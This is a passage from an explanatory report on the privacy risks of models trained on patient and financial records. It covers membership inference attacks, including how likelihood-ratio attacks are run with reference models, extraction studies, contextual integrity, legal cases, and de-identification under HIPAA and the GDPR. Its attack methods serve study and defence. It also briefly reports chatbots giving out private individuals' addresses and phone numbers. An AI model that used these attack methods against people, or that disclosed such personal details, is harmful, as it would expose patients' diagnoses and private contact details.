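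Membership in the training data reveals whatever the people in it have in common, which depends on whose records the developer chose. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. A routine blood test does not show that someone has cancer, but everyone in that model's training data had it, so membership reveals the diagnosis. For a model trained on all of a hospital's patients, membership shows only that the person was once treated there. The family-medicine model that Ronaghi and colleagues tested falls in between, because membership would show that a patient had at least one of their six diagnoses but not which. If a bank trained a model only on customers in debt collection, membership would likewise reveal that a customer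 had been in debt collection.

### Comparing models with and without the record

A model's high confidence on a record is weak evidence that it was trained on that record, because a model can also be confident about an easy record it was not trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the likelihood-ratio attack, which corrects for this by comparing how confident models are about the same record when they have trained on it and when they have not.

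The attacker begins by training reference models, which imitate the target model, on random samples of similar data. About half of the samples include the record and the rest leave it out. The attacker then gives the record to every reference model and notes the probability p that each assigns to the correct answer. Converting p to ln(p/(1 − p)) spreads out the values close to 100%, so that a normal (bell-shaped) curve fits each group of models reasonably well. Finally, the attacker queries the target model, converts its answer to the same scale, calls the result c and calculates

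Λ = (height at c of the curve for models with the record) / (height at c of the curve for models without it).

A ratio well above 1 suggests membership. Suppose the target model is 95% confident about a patient's scan, which is 2.94 in log-odds. If reference models trained on the scan average 3 and the others average 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.8, the ratio is about 19. If the scan is easy to classify and the averages are 3 and 2.9, the same 95% gives a ratio of about 1, and the attacker learns almost nothing about membership.

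The distance between the two curves also shows how exposed a record is:

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)).

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation for models trained on the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are those for models trained without it, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The hard scan in the example has an AUROC of 0.96 and the easy one has 0.54.

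### Seven clinical datasets

Knolle and colleagues used this formula to measure the risk to each patient separately. Earlier audits usually attacked one model and reported a single score for all its records. Their study covered seven datasets: chest X-rays from two hospitals, skin photographs, eye scans, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 target models, each on a random half of the patients, so any given patient's records were used to train about 100 of them. They gave each patient the highest score among that patient's records, because identifying one record is enough to show that the patient's data was used in training.

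On average, the attack did little better than guessing, but every dataset contained a small group of highly vulnerable patients, and for some the attack was almost perfect. Taking each patient's highest score exaggerates the risk a little, since some scores are high by luck. But with 100 models on each side, the standard error for a record with a true score of 0.5 is only about 0.04, so luck cannot explain scores of 0.95.

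The number of exposed patients increased with model size. For the skin photographs, the researchers compared two sizes of residual network, a common design for image models, with a vision transformer, a newer design.

| Model | Share with an AUROC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|
| Smaller residual network | None |
| Larger residual network | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, images 64 pixels wide | 1 in 1,000 |
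| Same transformer design, images 128 pixels wide | 1 in 10 |

Knolle and colleagues describe this as an effect of model capacity, but the largest increase came between two versions of the same design that received images of different sizes. Finer image detail may therefore matter as much as the number of parameters. This dataset also has no patient identifiers, so the researchers counted each of its 16,523 images as a separate patient. Exposure rose with model size on one of the much larger chest X-ray sets too, though the attack was generally less successful there.

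All of these models were diagnostic classifiers, not language models, and most had only about 1.5 million parameters. The researchers did not determine whether the same uneven pattern of risk extends to attacks other than membership inference, such as extraction. They expect their method to work on models that generate text or images, but with much more computation. According to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle plans to study such models next.

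### Unequal risk between groups of patients

To see who was most exposed, Knolle and colleagues compared the highest-scoring 1% of records with the whole dataset. Among the emergency records, patients insured through Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes, appeared in this group 126% more often than expected from their share of the data. Black patients appeared 31% more often, and patients with cancer 18% more often.

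These percentages describe relative risk. The most exposed group is the top 1% of all records, so an excess of 126% means that about 2.3% of Medicaid records were in it. An attack on a record in this group would not necessarily succeed, because in a dataset where most scores are close to 0.5, some of the highest scores may still be modest.

The mammograms showed a much larger difference. Images with findings suspicious for cancer were over-represented by 1,179%, so almost 13% of them were in the most exposed group. The researchers had trained the models only to estimate breast density and had never given them the tumour findings. A sensitive fact can therefore affect a patient's privacy even if the model does not predict it.

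Most of the heavily over-represented groups made up less than 20% of their dataset, which fits Feldman's argument that models store unusual cases. But the correlation between a group's size and its over-representation was weak to moderate, so size explains only part of the difference.

### Clinical language models

Published membership tests on clinical language models have found less leakage, though most used weaker methods than the likelihood-ratio attack. In *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021) trained BERT, a smaller version called DistilBERT, and GPT-2 on hospital notes. They measured leakage as the share of training samples a test flagged minus the share of other samples it flagged. The highest figure was about 7 percentage points, for GPT-2, with an attack that required access to the model's parameters. A test with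 that score might flag 57% of the training samples and 50% of the others, which is too many false alarms to identify whose records were used.

Jagannatha and colleagues also reported two findings that anticipate the later work on classifiers. Leakage was higher when they averaged the model's error over all of a patient's notes, and for most models it tended to be higher for patients with rarer combinations of diagnoses.

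In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested Llemr, a model fine-tuned to answer questions about MIMIC-IV records. They used the probability the model assigned to each answer to predict whether a question-and-answer pair was in its training data, testing 10,000 training pairs and 10,000 pairs held out for evaluation. The AUROC was 0.539. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the held-out pairs, the test correctly flagged 1.46% of the training pairs, compared with the 1% expected from guessing. It worked equally well with paraphrased questions and answers, so an attacker may not need the exact wording.

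The researchers describe this as work in progress. They used no reference models, so their test could not distinguish an answer the model had trained on from one that was easy to predict. They also tested each question-answer pair separately, although weak evidence from several questions about one patient could add up.

Results for other fine-tuned models vary widely, so Llemr's low score does not reliably predict how other medical models will score. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports the same kind of simple test on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test identified 4.2% of the training examples from a healthcare dataset and 26.6% of those from a set of medical instructions.

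Fine-tuning also allows a stronger test that does not require the attacker to train a model, because the original model can serve as the reference. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look at the tokens that the fine-tuned model still gets wrong. If the fine-tuned model gives the true tokens more probability than the original model did, it was probably trained on the text. When a hospital fine-tunes a public model on its notes, outsiders can use the public model as the reference.

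A hospital can get an early warning of this risk without running an attack, by comparing a model's error on new data with its error on training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the ratio of the first to the second was strongly related to the likelihood-ratio attack's success against classifiers. For Ronaghi and colleagues' model, the ratio was about 4 at the end of training, so that model would be easy to attack if the relationship also holds for language models.

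### The dispute over large pretrained models

Researchers disagree about whether membership tests work on large models that have seen most of their training text only once. Some early studies reported AUROCs above 0.7. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues ran five tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that the tests did little better than guessing. The AUROC was no higher than 0.6 for any type of text except computer code.

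They suggest two explanations. The models made only about one pass through a huge collection, so each document left little trace. Many documents outside the training data also shared text with documents inside it. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in biomedical papers that the developers held out also appeared in the training data. Hospital notes may overlap even more because they contain templates and copied paragraphs.

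Duan and colleagues also showed how the earlier successes could have come about. When they compared Wikipedia articles from the training data with held-out articles from the same period, the best test scored 0.579 on the largest model. It scored 0.796 on the same model when they replaced the held-out articles with ones written after August 2023. The newer articles were less predictable because they covered new events and used new terms, so the test was partly detecting an article's date.

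A simple check for this error is to try to separate the two groups without using the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on a popular benchmark that divided Wikipedia articles by date. A classifier that only counted words identified 94.7% of the training articles with 5% false alarms, far better than the best published attack. To get comparable groups, Wang and colleagues used partly trained models whose developers had shuffled the training data. They counted text used before a chosen point in training as members and text that came after it as non-members. On these groups, six published attacks did no better than chance against models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

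A hospital could make the same mistake by comparing last year's patients, whose notes it used in training, with this year's, whose notes it did not. New drugs or a revised template could then look like leakage. One of Knolle and colleagues' experiments has a similar problem. It tested a realistic attack, which needed only one reference model, on two public chest X-ray models. The attack scored 0.61 and 0.65, but the members came from one hospital and the non-members from another, so it may have succeeded partly by picking up differences between the hospitals. The researchers caution against comparing these scores with those from randomly divided data.

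Stronger attacks have since shown that pretrained models retain evidence of membership. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to run the likelihood-ratio attack on models with up to a billion parameters. For models trained with one pass over a typical amount of data, the attack's AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. In a separate run, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

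The clearest measurement comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, but replaced some of the text with one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. The official model, trained on the same data without these documents, served as an almost ideal reference. For documents the new model had seen once, the test's AUROC was 0.767, but at a 1% false-positive rate it detected only 3.8% of them. Tests without a reference model scored an AUROC of at most 0.566, which helps explain why Duan and colleagues found membership tests so ineffective.

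Repetition made documents much easier to identify. The test identified 6% of scientific papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, although for most repetition counts the figures come from only about 100 pairs. Short, formulaic texts were also easier to identify. With a separate threshold for each source, the test identified 52% of posts from a question-and-answer site that the model had trained on once, compared with 5.5% of full scientific papers.

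Combining documents helped even more. When Banaei and colleagues compared the average score of 20 inserted documents with that of 20 others, the AUROC rose to 0.990. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues had already argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that these tests work on language models only when the attacker has several documents. A patient's notes often repeat each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated documents. Even so, a hospital that tests notes one at a time will underestimate the risk to the patient.

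In the same experiment, scientific papers that the researchers had left out of training also became more probable, because the model had trained on similar papers. This effect was almost twice as large as the extra effect of inserting a paper. Similarly, a patient whose notes were left out of training could be wrongly identified as a member because the model had learned the hospital's style. The comparison group therefore has to come from the same hospital, and preferably the same clinics.

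### What the attacker already has

According to TUM's press release on the classifier study, *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), an attacker needs access to the model, data about the person in question, and computers running models trained on similar data. The harm is greatly limited because the attacker must already have the person's data. For example, an attacker learns almost nothing new from a membership test on a stolen clinic note that mentions HIV. The test is most dangerous when the data look harmless, such as routine blood results, and the attacker knows that everyone in the training set had the same disease.

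The attacker may not need the complete record. When Knolle and colleagues gave the emergency models only a patient's age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, the attack was less successful overall but still worked well for some patients. The same was true when they used only one of an electrocardiogram's 12 signals, the one that resembles a smartwatch recording. Removing names from the training data does not prevent such an attack, because the attacker already knows whose record is being tested.

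Hiding the model's probabilities would block most of these tests, but chat training provides much less protection. Banaei and colleagues trained both of their models with the full official process that turns OLMo 2 into an assistant, and the average effect of inserting a document was still 89% as large as before.

An attacker with evidence that a record was used in training may still be unable to recover its text. Of the 1,000 passages that Hayes and colleagues' attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. But extracting even the easiest of those 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A hospital therefore cannot substitute a membership test for an extraction test, or vice versa.

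### Average or worst-case risk

Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to explain why average accuracy is a poor measure of privacy. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first seriously harms a few people, while the second is useless. In a real case, a simple test of whether images had been used to train a classifier was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of images it rated most likely to have been used.

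Knolle and colleagues conclude that audits should report the risk to each patient. Their evidence supports this, although TUM overstates the danger somewhat by describing some patients as identifiable with near-100% certainty. If the test scores for members and non-members form bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.95 means that a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members detects half of the members. The reliability of a positive result also depends on how likely membership was before the test.

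If a model was trained only on people with a sensitive condition, the decision to release it should depend on the risk to the most exposed patient, because each successful attack discloses a diagnosis. For a model trained on a hospital's general population, membership reveals much less, and the risk of extraction is a better basis for the decision. Requiring that no patient be exposed would rule out most models trained without differential privacy, since a large dataset nearly always contains someone unusual. Knolle and colleagues instead recommend assessing what membership would disclose, then protecting vulnerable models with differential privacy, strict access controls or both.

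Measuring the worst case is practical for small classifiers. The researchers estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 900 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Training 200 versions of a language model with billions of parameters would take far more computing time, so a hospital that wants to release such a model could not afford to make the same measurement for each patient.

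## How a reproduced record harms a person

The tests described so far count copied passages, correct diagnoses and correct guesses about whether a record was in the training data. None of these harms anyone by itself. A copied line from a medical record hurts the patient only if several other things happen.

### From output to injury

Suppose a model trained on a clinic's notes writes that Ruth Calder, the invented patient from the first section, has HIV. A reader can use this against her only if the text describes a real person and the reader connects it with her, learns something new from it, and is able to act on it.

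Each of these conditions is often unmet. The patient may not exist, or the diagnosis may belong to someone else. A description without a name, such as "a 47-year-old with a persistent cough", fits thousands of people, although a neighbour may recognise Calder from details that mean nothing to a stranger. MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* adds that patients with unique conditions are especially easy to identify. Calder's doctor learns nothing from the output, and neither does an attacker who had to type her diagnosis into the prompt to get it back. Much of a record, such as a normal potassium level, is useless to anyone outside the clinic.

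The expected number of injuries is therefore a product:

injuries = N × P(real) × P(linked) × P(new) × P(used).

Here N is the number of outputs that appear to describe a patient, and each probability applies only to outputs that have met the earlier conditions. As an invented example, suppose 600 of 1,000 outputs describe real patients, and readers can link 60 of those to a particular person, learn something new from 30 of the 60, and act on three of the 30. In such a case, the number of copied passages can be much larger than the number of injuries.

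Harm is much more likely when someone asks about a particular patient. Calder asked her clinic not to tell her husband about the HIV test. If he enters her name and the details of her last appointment into a language model, he already knows whom the answer concerns, it tells him something new, and he can act on it the same evening. Only the answer's truth is uncertain, and he may act without checking it.

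### Privacy as an appropriate flow of information

A breach of confidence can also wrong someone even if it has no further consequences. If a receptionist reads Calder's note out of curiosity and does nothing with it, most people would still think the clinic had failed her. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity accounts for this. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she proposed judging a disclosure by the norms of the setting the information came from.

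Nissenbaum's later article *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes every flow of information by five features. The table applies them to Calder's diagnosis.

| Feature | At the clinic | From a public model |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Calder | Calder |
| Sender | Calder | Whoever runs the model |
| Recipient | Her doctor | Anyone who asks |
| Type of information | HIV status | HIV status |
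| Transmission principle (the condition for sharing) | In confidence | None |

The sender, the recipient and the condition have all changed, so the model's output breaks the norm under which Calder gave the information.

Under the theory, a new flow of information that breaks an established norm is not always harmful. Whether it is better or worse than the old flow depends on the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. A doctor who reports an infection to public health officials may override the patient's wishes and still act appropriately, because preventing contagion is one of the purposes of medicine. A hospital could defend training on notes in the same way if the model improved care, but that defence would not cover an output that revealed Calder's diagnosis to her husband.

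Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity leaves a lot to judgement. It starts from a presumption in favour of existing norms, and Nissenbaum accepts that critics may see these as the norms of the powerful. Hospitals also have no long-standing norm about training language models. For practices without a clear precedent, Nissenbaum now allows an evaluator to consider interests, values and purposes directly.

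A company can share people's financial information beyond the purpose they agreed to without making it public. According to Edaily, a South Korean court held in June 2026 that customers of the payment company Kakao Pay had agreed to the use of their information for identity checks and billing, but not to its transfer to others or its use in scores that estimate how likely Apple's customers are to default. Kakao Pay had also sent Alipay information about customers who did not use Apple's services.

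Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, apply contextual integrity to language models. By their standard, a model that preserves privacy reveals private information only in the right contexts and to the right people. They point out that people memorise secrets too, and keep them by judging whom they may tell. Models were poor at making this judgement in 2022. Some chatbots now refuse to give out a private person's phone number, but this offers little protection once people can download the model and undo its chat training.

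A private fact about one person usually appears in other people's text too. In the Enron archive, an employee emailed their wife's social security number to a colleague, though she did not work for the company. Calder's note contains a fact about her marriage, and her husband never agreed to the clinic recording it. A fact can also circulate widely without becoming public. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leaked set of financial documents, for over a year before they published anything.

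Brown, Lee and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text intended for the public, except when a model is fine-tuned on a user's own data and used only by that person. This restriction would rule out almost every hospital model, even one that only the patients' own clinicians could use. Contextual integrity is less strict, because a note that reaches the patient's own doctor through a model has stayed in its setting. But the same model could reveal Calder's diagnosis to an employee with no part in her care, so the hospital would have to control who can ask about each patient.

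### Memorised fact or medical inference

A model can also disclose a diagnosis it never stored by inferring it from other facts. This may make no difference to Calder, since her husband learns that she has HIV either way. But it matters to a hospital deciding what to train on, because leaving out Calder's note prevents only the disclosures that depend on it. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms that govern simple facts are enough to govern the conclusions that software draws from them.

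Tonekaboni and colleagues designed six tests for models of coded hospital records with this distinction in mind. In one test, they prompted their model with either demographic facts or the first codes of a patient's record, after removing codes directly related to the sensitive diagnosis. The model then generated possible futures for the patient, and the researchers flagged the patient if more than 30% of these contained the diagnosis. The last two columns of the table describe the flags raised when the prompt contained 50 codes.

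| Type of diagnosis | AUROC, demographics | AUROC, 50 codes | Flags that were correct | Patients with the diagnosis who were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.55 | 0.74 | 41% | 2% |
| Substance abuse | 0.62 | 0.75 | 58% | 8% |
| Mental health | 0.60 | 0.72 | 72% | 11% |

Demographic facts gave results close to chance and produced no flags. Fifty codes helped the model rank patients, but the flags missed most of the people with each diagnosis and were often wrong. An attacker would also need to already have a substantial part of the patient's hospital record. The researchers did not publish the same figures for patients outside the training data, so the improvement could come entirely from medical inference.

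A more accurate output does not necessarily do more harm. When Tonekaboni and colleagues measured how closely the model could reproduce the rest of a patient's record, it was most accurate on short histories made up mostly of common laboratory tests, often with normal values.

The researchers distinguished memory from inference by checking whether the prompt contained a medical reason for the diagnosis. The tuberculosis case from the first section illustrates this check, and the alcohol-abuse prediction was an actual output for which the prompt gave no such reason. Someone has to decide which reasons are good enough, and a model may have learned a real statistical link that a doctor would overlook.

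A further test changes one personal detail in the prompt, such as the patient's age or a rare diagnosis code, and leaves the rest the same. The model has probably memorised one patient's record if this small change makes the sensitive diagnosis disappear, and is probably drawing on a general pattern if the diagnosis remains. An appendix to the paper reverses this interpretation, apparently by mistake.

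The test worked on artificial data. The researchers built a small model with a planted rule that any sequence starting with 0 and 1 must lead to the rare digit 9. When they changed the first digit, the share of generated sequences containing a 9 fell from 100% to about 2.4%.

Memorisation is harder to distinguish from a general pattern in real patients, because age is also a medical clue. The researchers tried different ages for one patient with hepatitis C and one with alcohol abuse. The model made similar predictions at nearby ages, which suggests a general pattern. It was less likely to predict alcohol abuse at older ages, but that could reflect what it had learned about age and drinking rather than memorisation of one patient's record.

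Ronaghi and colleagues compared similar patients inside and outside the training data. This method is more reliable because it does not require anyone to judge the medical reasoning.

### What happens when records get out

Ronaghi and colleagues worked with a clinician to choose six diagnoses whose disclosure can cause substantial harm. They cite research and official sources that link such disclosures to stigma, violence, legal consequences, and discrimination by employers and insurers. This evidence supports the claim that exposure can be serious, but it does not show how often a leaked diagnosis leads to job loss or assault.

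The harm depends on who learns the fact. An employer who discovers that an applicant has bipolar disorder can turn them down without giving a reason. One of the cited works covers bills and insurance letters, which can alert a violent partner to an appointment that the patient had kept quiet. Where abortion is a crime, a medical record can be used as evidence. Another cited work examines surveillance and the criminalisation of abortion since the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it in 2022.

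Exposed customer data helps fraudsters, because a caller who knows what someone has bought sounds more convincing. GALA's *Thailand's PDPC Signals Tougher Enforcement with Multi-Million Baht Fines* reports that the Thai data-protection regulator fined an electronics retailer 7 million baht after fraudulent call centres misused its customers' details. The regulator also fined a private hospital more than 1.2 million baht because patient records sent for disposal ended up as wrappers for sweets.

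Fear of exposure can do harm even when nothing leaks. Nissenbaum argues that patients who expect their information to reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, switch doctors or avoid care altogether, and that those with infectious diseases then endanger others too. This is an argument about incentives, not a measured effect. If it is right, a widely reported leak from one hospital's model could cause the same behaviour in patients whose notes were never in the training data.

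Most of the documented harms have ordinary causes, such as a hacked server or a careless contractor. According to MIT News, the US Department of Health and Human Services recorded 747 breaches of health information in 24 months, each affecting more than 500 people. The department classed most of them as hacking or IT incidents.

### No confirmed injury from a repeated record

No public case appears to confirm that a language model has harmed someone by repeating their medical or financial record from its training data. The closest case is the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, which selected its replies from a database of real messages. Asia Business Daily's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* reports that users of a dating app run by the chatbot's developer protested that their private conversations seemed to have leaked.

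In June 2025, a Seoul court ordered the chatbot developer Scatter Lab to pay damages of 100,000 to 400,000 won per person, or about $73 to $290 (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). According to Hogan Lovells, the court found that Scatter Lab had failed to obtain clear consent, and rejected its arguments that the messages were sufficiently pseudonymised and that the training counted as scientific research. The awards therefore appear to rest on how Scatter Lab used the messages rather than on what the chatbot repeated, so they do not establish an injury from a repeated record either.

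Cases involving contact details are easier to find. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, discusses a test by the technology site Futurism in which the chatbot Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 private individuals. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, the journalist Matt Novak describes a later test in which Grok refused to give out his phone number. Another chatbot gave a former address of his and the phone number of a different Matt Novak. Chatbots that can search the web may have found such details there, so these cases are not clear evidence of memorisation.

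The lack of a confirmed injury is only weak evidence that models are safe. Few hospitals appear to have released text-generating models trained on identifiable notes, so such an injury has had few chances to occur. An injury would also be hard to detect, because someone who learns Calder's diagnosis from a model has no reason to tell her, and an employer who turns her down need not explain why.

Even victims of ordinary breaches can struggle to prove what happened to their data. About 2,500 people are suing the South Korean card company Lotte Card over a breach, each seeking 500,000 won. Kim (2026) reports in *'2500명' 롯데카드 집단소송 2차 변론기일* that the court told them at a hearing in August 2026 that they must prove which information had leaked. Someone harmed by a model's output would have to prove what the model had written and that the information came from its training data.

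Proving a leak does not guarantee compensation. In December 2025 the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) dismissed a damages appeal from a member of a website. A hacker had stolen the member's email address and encrypted password, along with data on about 403,000 other members.

### Compared with a stolen database

An attacker might gain more by stealing the records than by questioning a model about them. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of Tonekaboni's co-authors, told MIT News that there is very little risk if an attacker must already know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests. Someone who knows that much has little reason to attack a model for more. A criminal who wants thousands of card numbers would also much prefer a stolen database, because it contains complete records, while a model returns fragments that may be invented.

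This is a good objection to tests that give the attacker long extracts from a record. It is less convincing against Ronaghi and colleagues' appointment prompt, because a reminder email contains no laboratory results or diagnoses. It also depends on the attacker being able to steal records or buy stolen ones. Calder's husband probably can't do either, but he can type a question into a chatbot. A widely available model would let any curious colleague or suspicious employer do the same, whereas a model that only a small clinical team can use adds much less risk.

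Restrictions on training can remove only the risk that the model adds. That risk is smaller for patients whose records criminals already have, so frequent ordinary breaches limit what the restrictions can achieve. This does not by itself make the added risk acceptable, particularly if a hospital creates it by choosing to release a model.

Once people have downloaded a model, the hospital cannot recall it. The same is true of a stolen database, so this is mainly a reason to keep the model on the hospital's own servers. But a stolen database is readable from the start, whereas attackers may extract more from a model as their methods improve. Brown, Lee and colleagues therefore argue that the results of current attacks understate the risk. They add that a model can preserve text that its author has since deleted or changed. If the clinic corrected a mistaken diagnosis in Calder's record, copies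 of an older model could still reproduce the mistake.

A model can also harm people by inventing things about them. In the earlier example of a condition that affects 1% of patients, two-thirds of the model's disclosures were false, yet a reader might believe them all. False answers can also affect people the user didn't ask about. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records that a user asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's phone number.

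Keeping private records out of training would help where those records supply true details that make a false diagnosis believable, such as Calder's date of birth and her doctor's name. It would not prevent invented diagnoses, because a model can make one up about anyone.

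## Removing names and other identifiers before training

De-identification is meant to stop readers from connecting a copied passage with a patient. Before training, software or staff delete names, dates and other identifiers or replace them with invented ones. Hospitals have a strong incentive to do this because the US privacy law HIPAA does not restrict what anyone does with a properly de-identified record, including training a model on it.

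### The two routes under HIPAA

HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, health insurers and the clearing houses that process their claims, so it does not cover most bank records. HHS, the US health department, describes two ways to de-identify a record under the law.

The simpler one, Safe Harbor, lists 18 kinds of identifier that the organisation must remove, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, account numbers, medical record numbers and full-face photographs. The list also applies to the patient's relatives, employers and household members, but not to doctors' names. The organisation must reduce dates to the year and replace ages over 89 with "90 or older". It must remove locations more specific than the state, except for the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The last item on the list is any other unique number, characteristic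 or code.

The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone. If it knows that a record gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university, removing the other identifiers is not enough.

The other route is expert determination, in which a statistical expert analyses the data and documents why the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is very small. HHS sets no numerical limit on this risk, because the same data may be safe with one recipient and risky with another. An expert can keep details that Safe Harbor would remove, such as exact dates, if the recipient has nothing to match them against. This judgement is harder when the data will train a model for public release, because the expert must consider everyone who might query the model.

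Under Safe Harbor, the invented note about Ruth Calder would become "[Name], 47, came in on [date] with weight loss and a persistent cough. HIV test positive. She has asked that her husband not be told." The diagnosis and the request remain because neither is on Safe Harbor's list of identifiers to remove.

### Pseudonymised and anonymous data in Europe

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, covers banks as well as hospitals. It treats data as pseudonymised if nobody can link them to a specific person without additional information, such as a key that matches codes to names. Pseudonymised data usually still count as personal data, while anonymous data fall outside the law. A file that meets the Safe Harbor standard could be either pseudonymised or anonymous under the GDPR.

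Whether coded data can be traced to a person can also depend on who holds it. In a case that the law firm William Fry summarises, an EU agency sent coded survey responses to the consultancy Deloitte and kept the key. The EU's Court of Justice held that, depending on the circumstances, such coding can prevent the recipient from identifying anyone.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national regulators, builds on that ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant, though it need not be zero. Partners, neighbours and rogue employees count among those who might identify someone, as well as strangers, and a contract forbidding it is not enough by itself. A dataset counts as anonymous only if everyone in it is protected. The EDPB also tells organisations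 not to describe data as "de-identified" if people are still identifiable, which would rule out some uses of the word that are normal in the United States.

One test in the guidelines is whether someone can draw a meaningful conclusion about a person from that person's own data. An organisation can check this by leaving out the person's records and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. The same comparison distinguishes memorisation from inference in a language model. In one of the guidelines' examples, a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain attributes tend to default, then applies this to a new customer. The old records can still be anonymous, because the conclusion about the new customer does not come from that customer's data.

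The rules may still change, because the EDPB has not yet finalised the guidelines and the EU is negotiating amendments to the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 that the amendments should not change the definition of personal data.

### How software finds identifiers

Nobody can check millions of notes by hand, so hospitals use software to remove identifiers. The oldest tools rely on rules and dictionaries, such as a pattern that matches phone numbers or a list of surnames. Later tools are models trained on notes in which people have marked the identifiers. Recent tools use general language models, which can use context to distinguish a nurse named May from the month.

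*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes a free tool that combines all three methods and runs on a hospital's own computer. The software cuts each note into overlapping chunks of 2,000 characters and asks a language model to list the identifiers in each one. It then looks for each listed item in the note and ignores any that aren't there. A clinical model and a set of rules search the same note, and the software replaces everything that any of the three flags. If any of the three fails, the tool returns nothing.

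Evaluators measure a tool's recall, the share of real identifiers it finds, and its precision, the share of its removals that were real identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on notes from a children's cancer service in Texas.

| Notes | Tool | Recall | Precision |
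|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care nursing notes | Burkin's full combination | 98.9% | 54% |
| Intensive-care nursing notes | The same without the clinical model | 96.5% | 83% |
| Intensive-care nursing notes | Stanford/Penn, a trained model | 96.1% | 64% |
| Childhood cancer notes | DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 70% |
| Childhood cancer notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88% |
| Childhood cancer notes | OpenMed PII, a trained model | 80.1% | 69% |
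| Childhood cancer notes | Stanford TiDE, rules and a trained model | 75.9% | 80% |

Results can be compared only when the tools were tested on the same notes. Burkin counted an identifier as found if the tool flagged any part of it, while Palacios and colleagues counted partial removal as a miss. Palacios and colleagues also ran TiDE without its usual list of each patient's known details, which lowers its score.

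Low precision also damages the records. Nearly half of what Burkin's full combination removed was ordinary text. A tool that mistakes Parkinson's disease for a surname deletes the diagnosis, and *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that wrong removals can change clinically relevant facts. In Burkin's test, asking the language model to double-check its own findings raised precision by only 3 points, and the model wrongly rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers.

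Rules alone work well on numbers with a fixed format. On the cancer notes, a purely rule-based search found only 57% of identifiers, but 96% of the items it removed were identifiers. Card and account numbers in a bank's messages should therefore be easier to remove than names or descriptions of a customer's circumstances.

### How misses accumulate

A tool with 99% recall leaves 10,000 identifiers in the training text for every million it should have removed. Burkin's test set of discharge summaries contained about 59 identifiers per document, so only about 17,000 such summaries would contain a million. If each miss is independent, the tool has a 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%, chance of finding all 59 identifiers in a summary, so nearly half of the summaries would keep at least one.

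In practice, the identifiers a tool misses are concentrated in certain summaries, so fewer summaries would be affected than if the misses were spread evenly, but some would keep several identifiers. A tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it in every note about that patient. The name then appears repeatedly in the training text, which makes a model more likely to memorise it.

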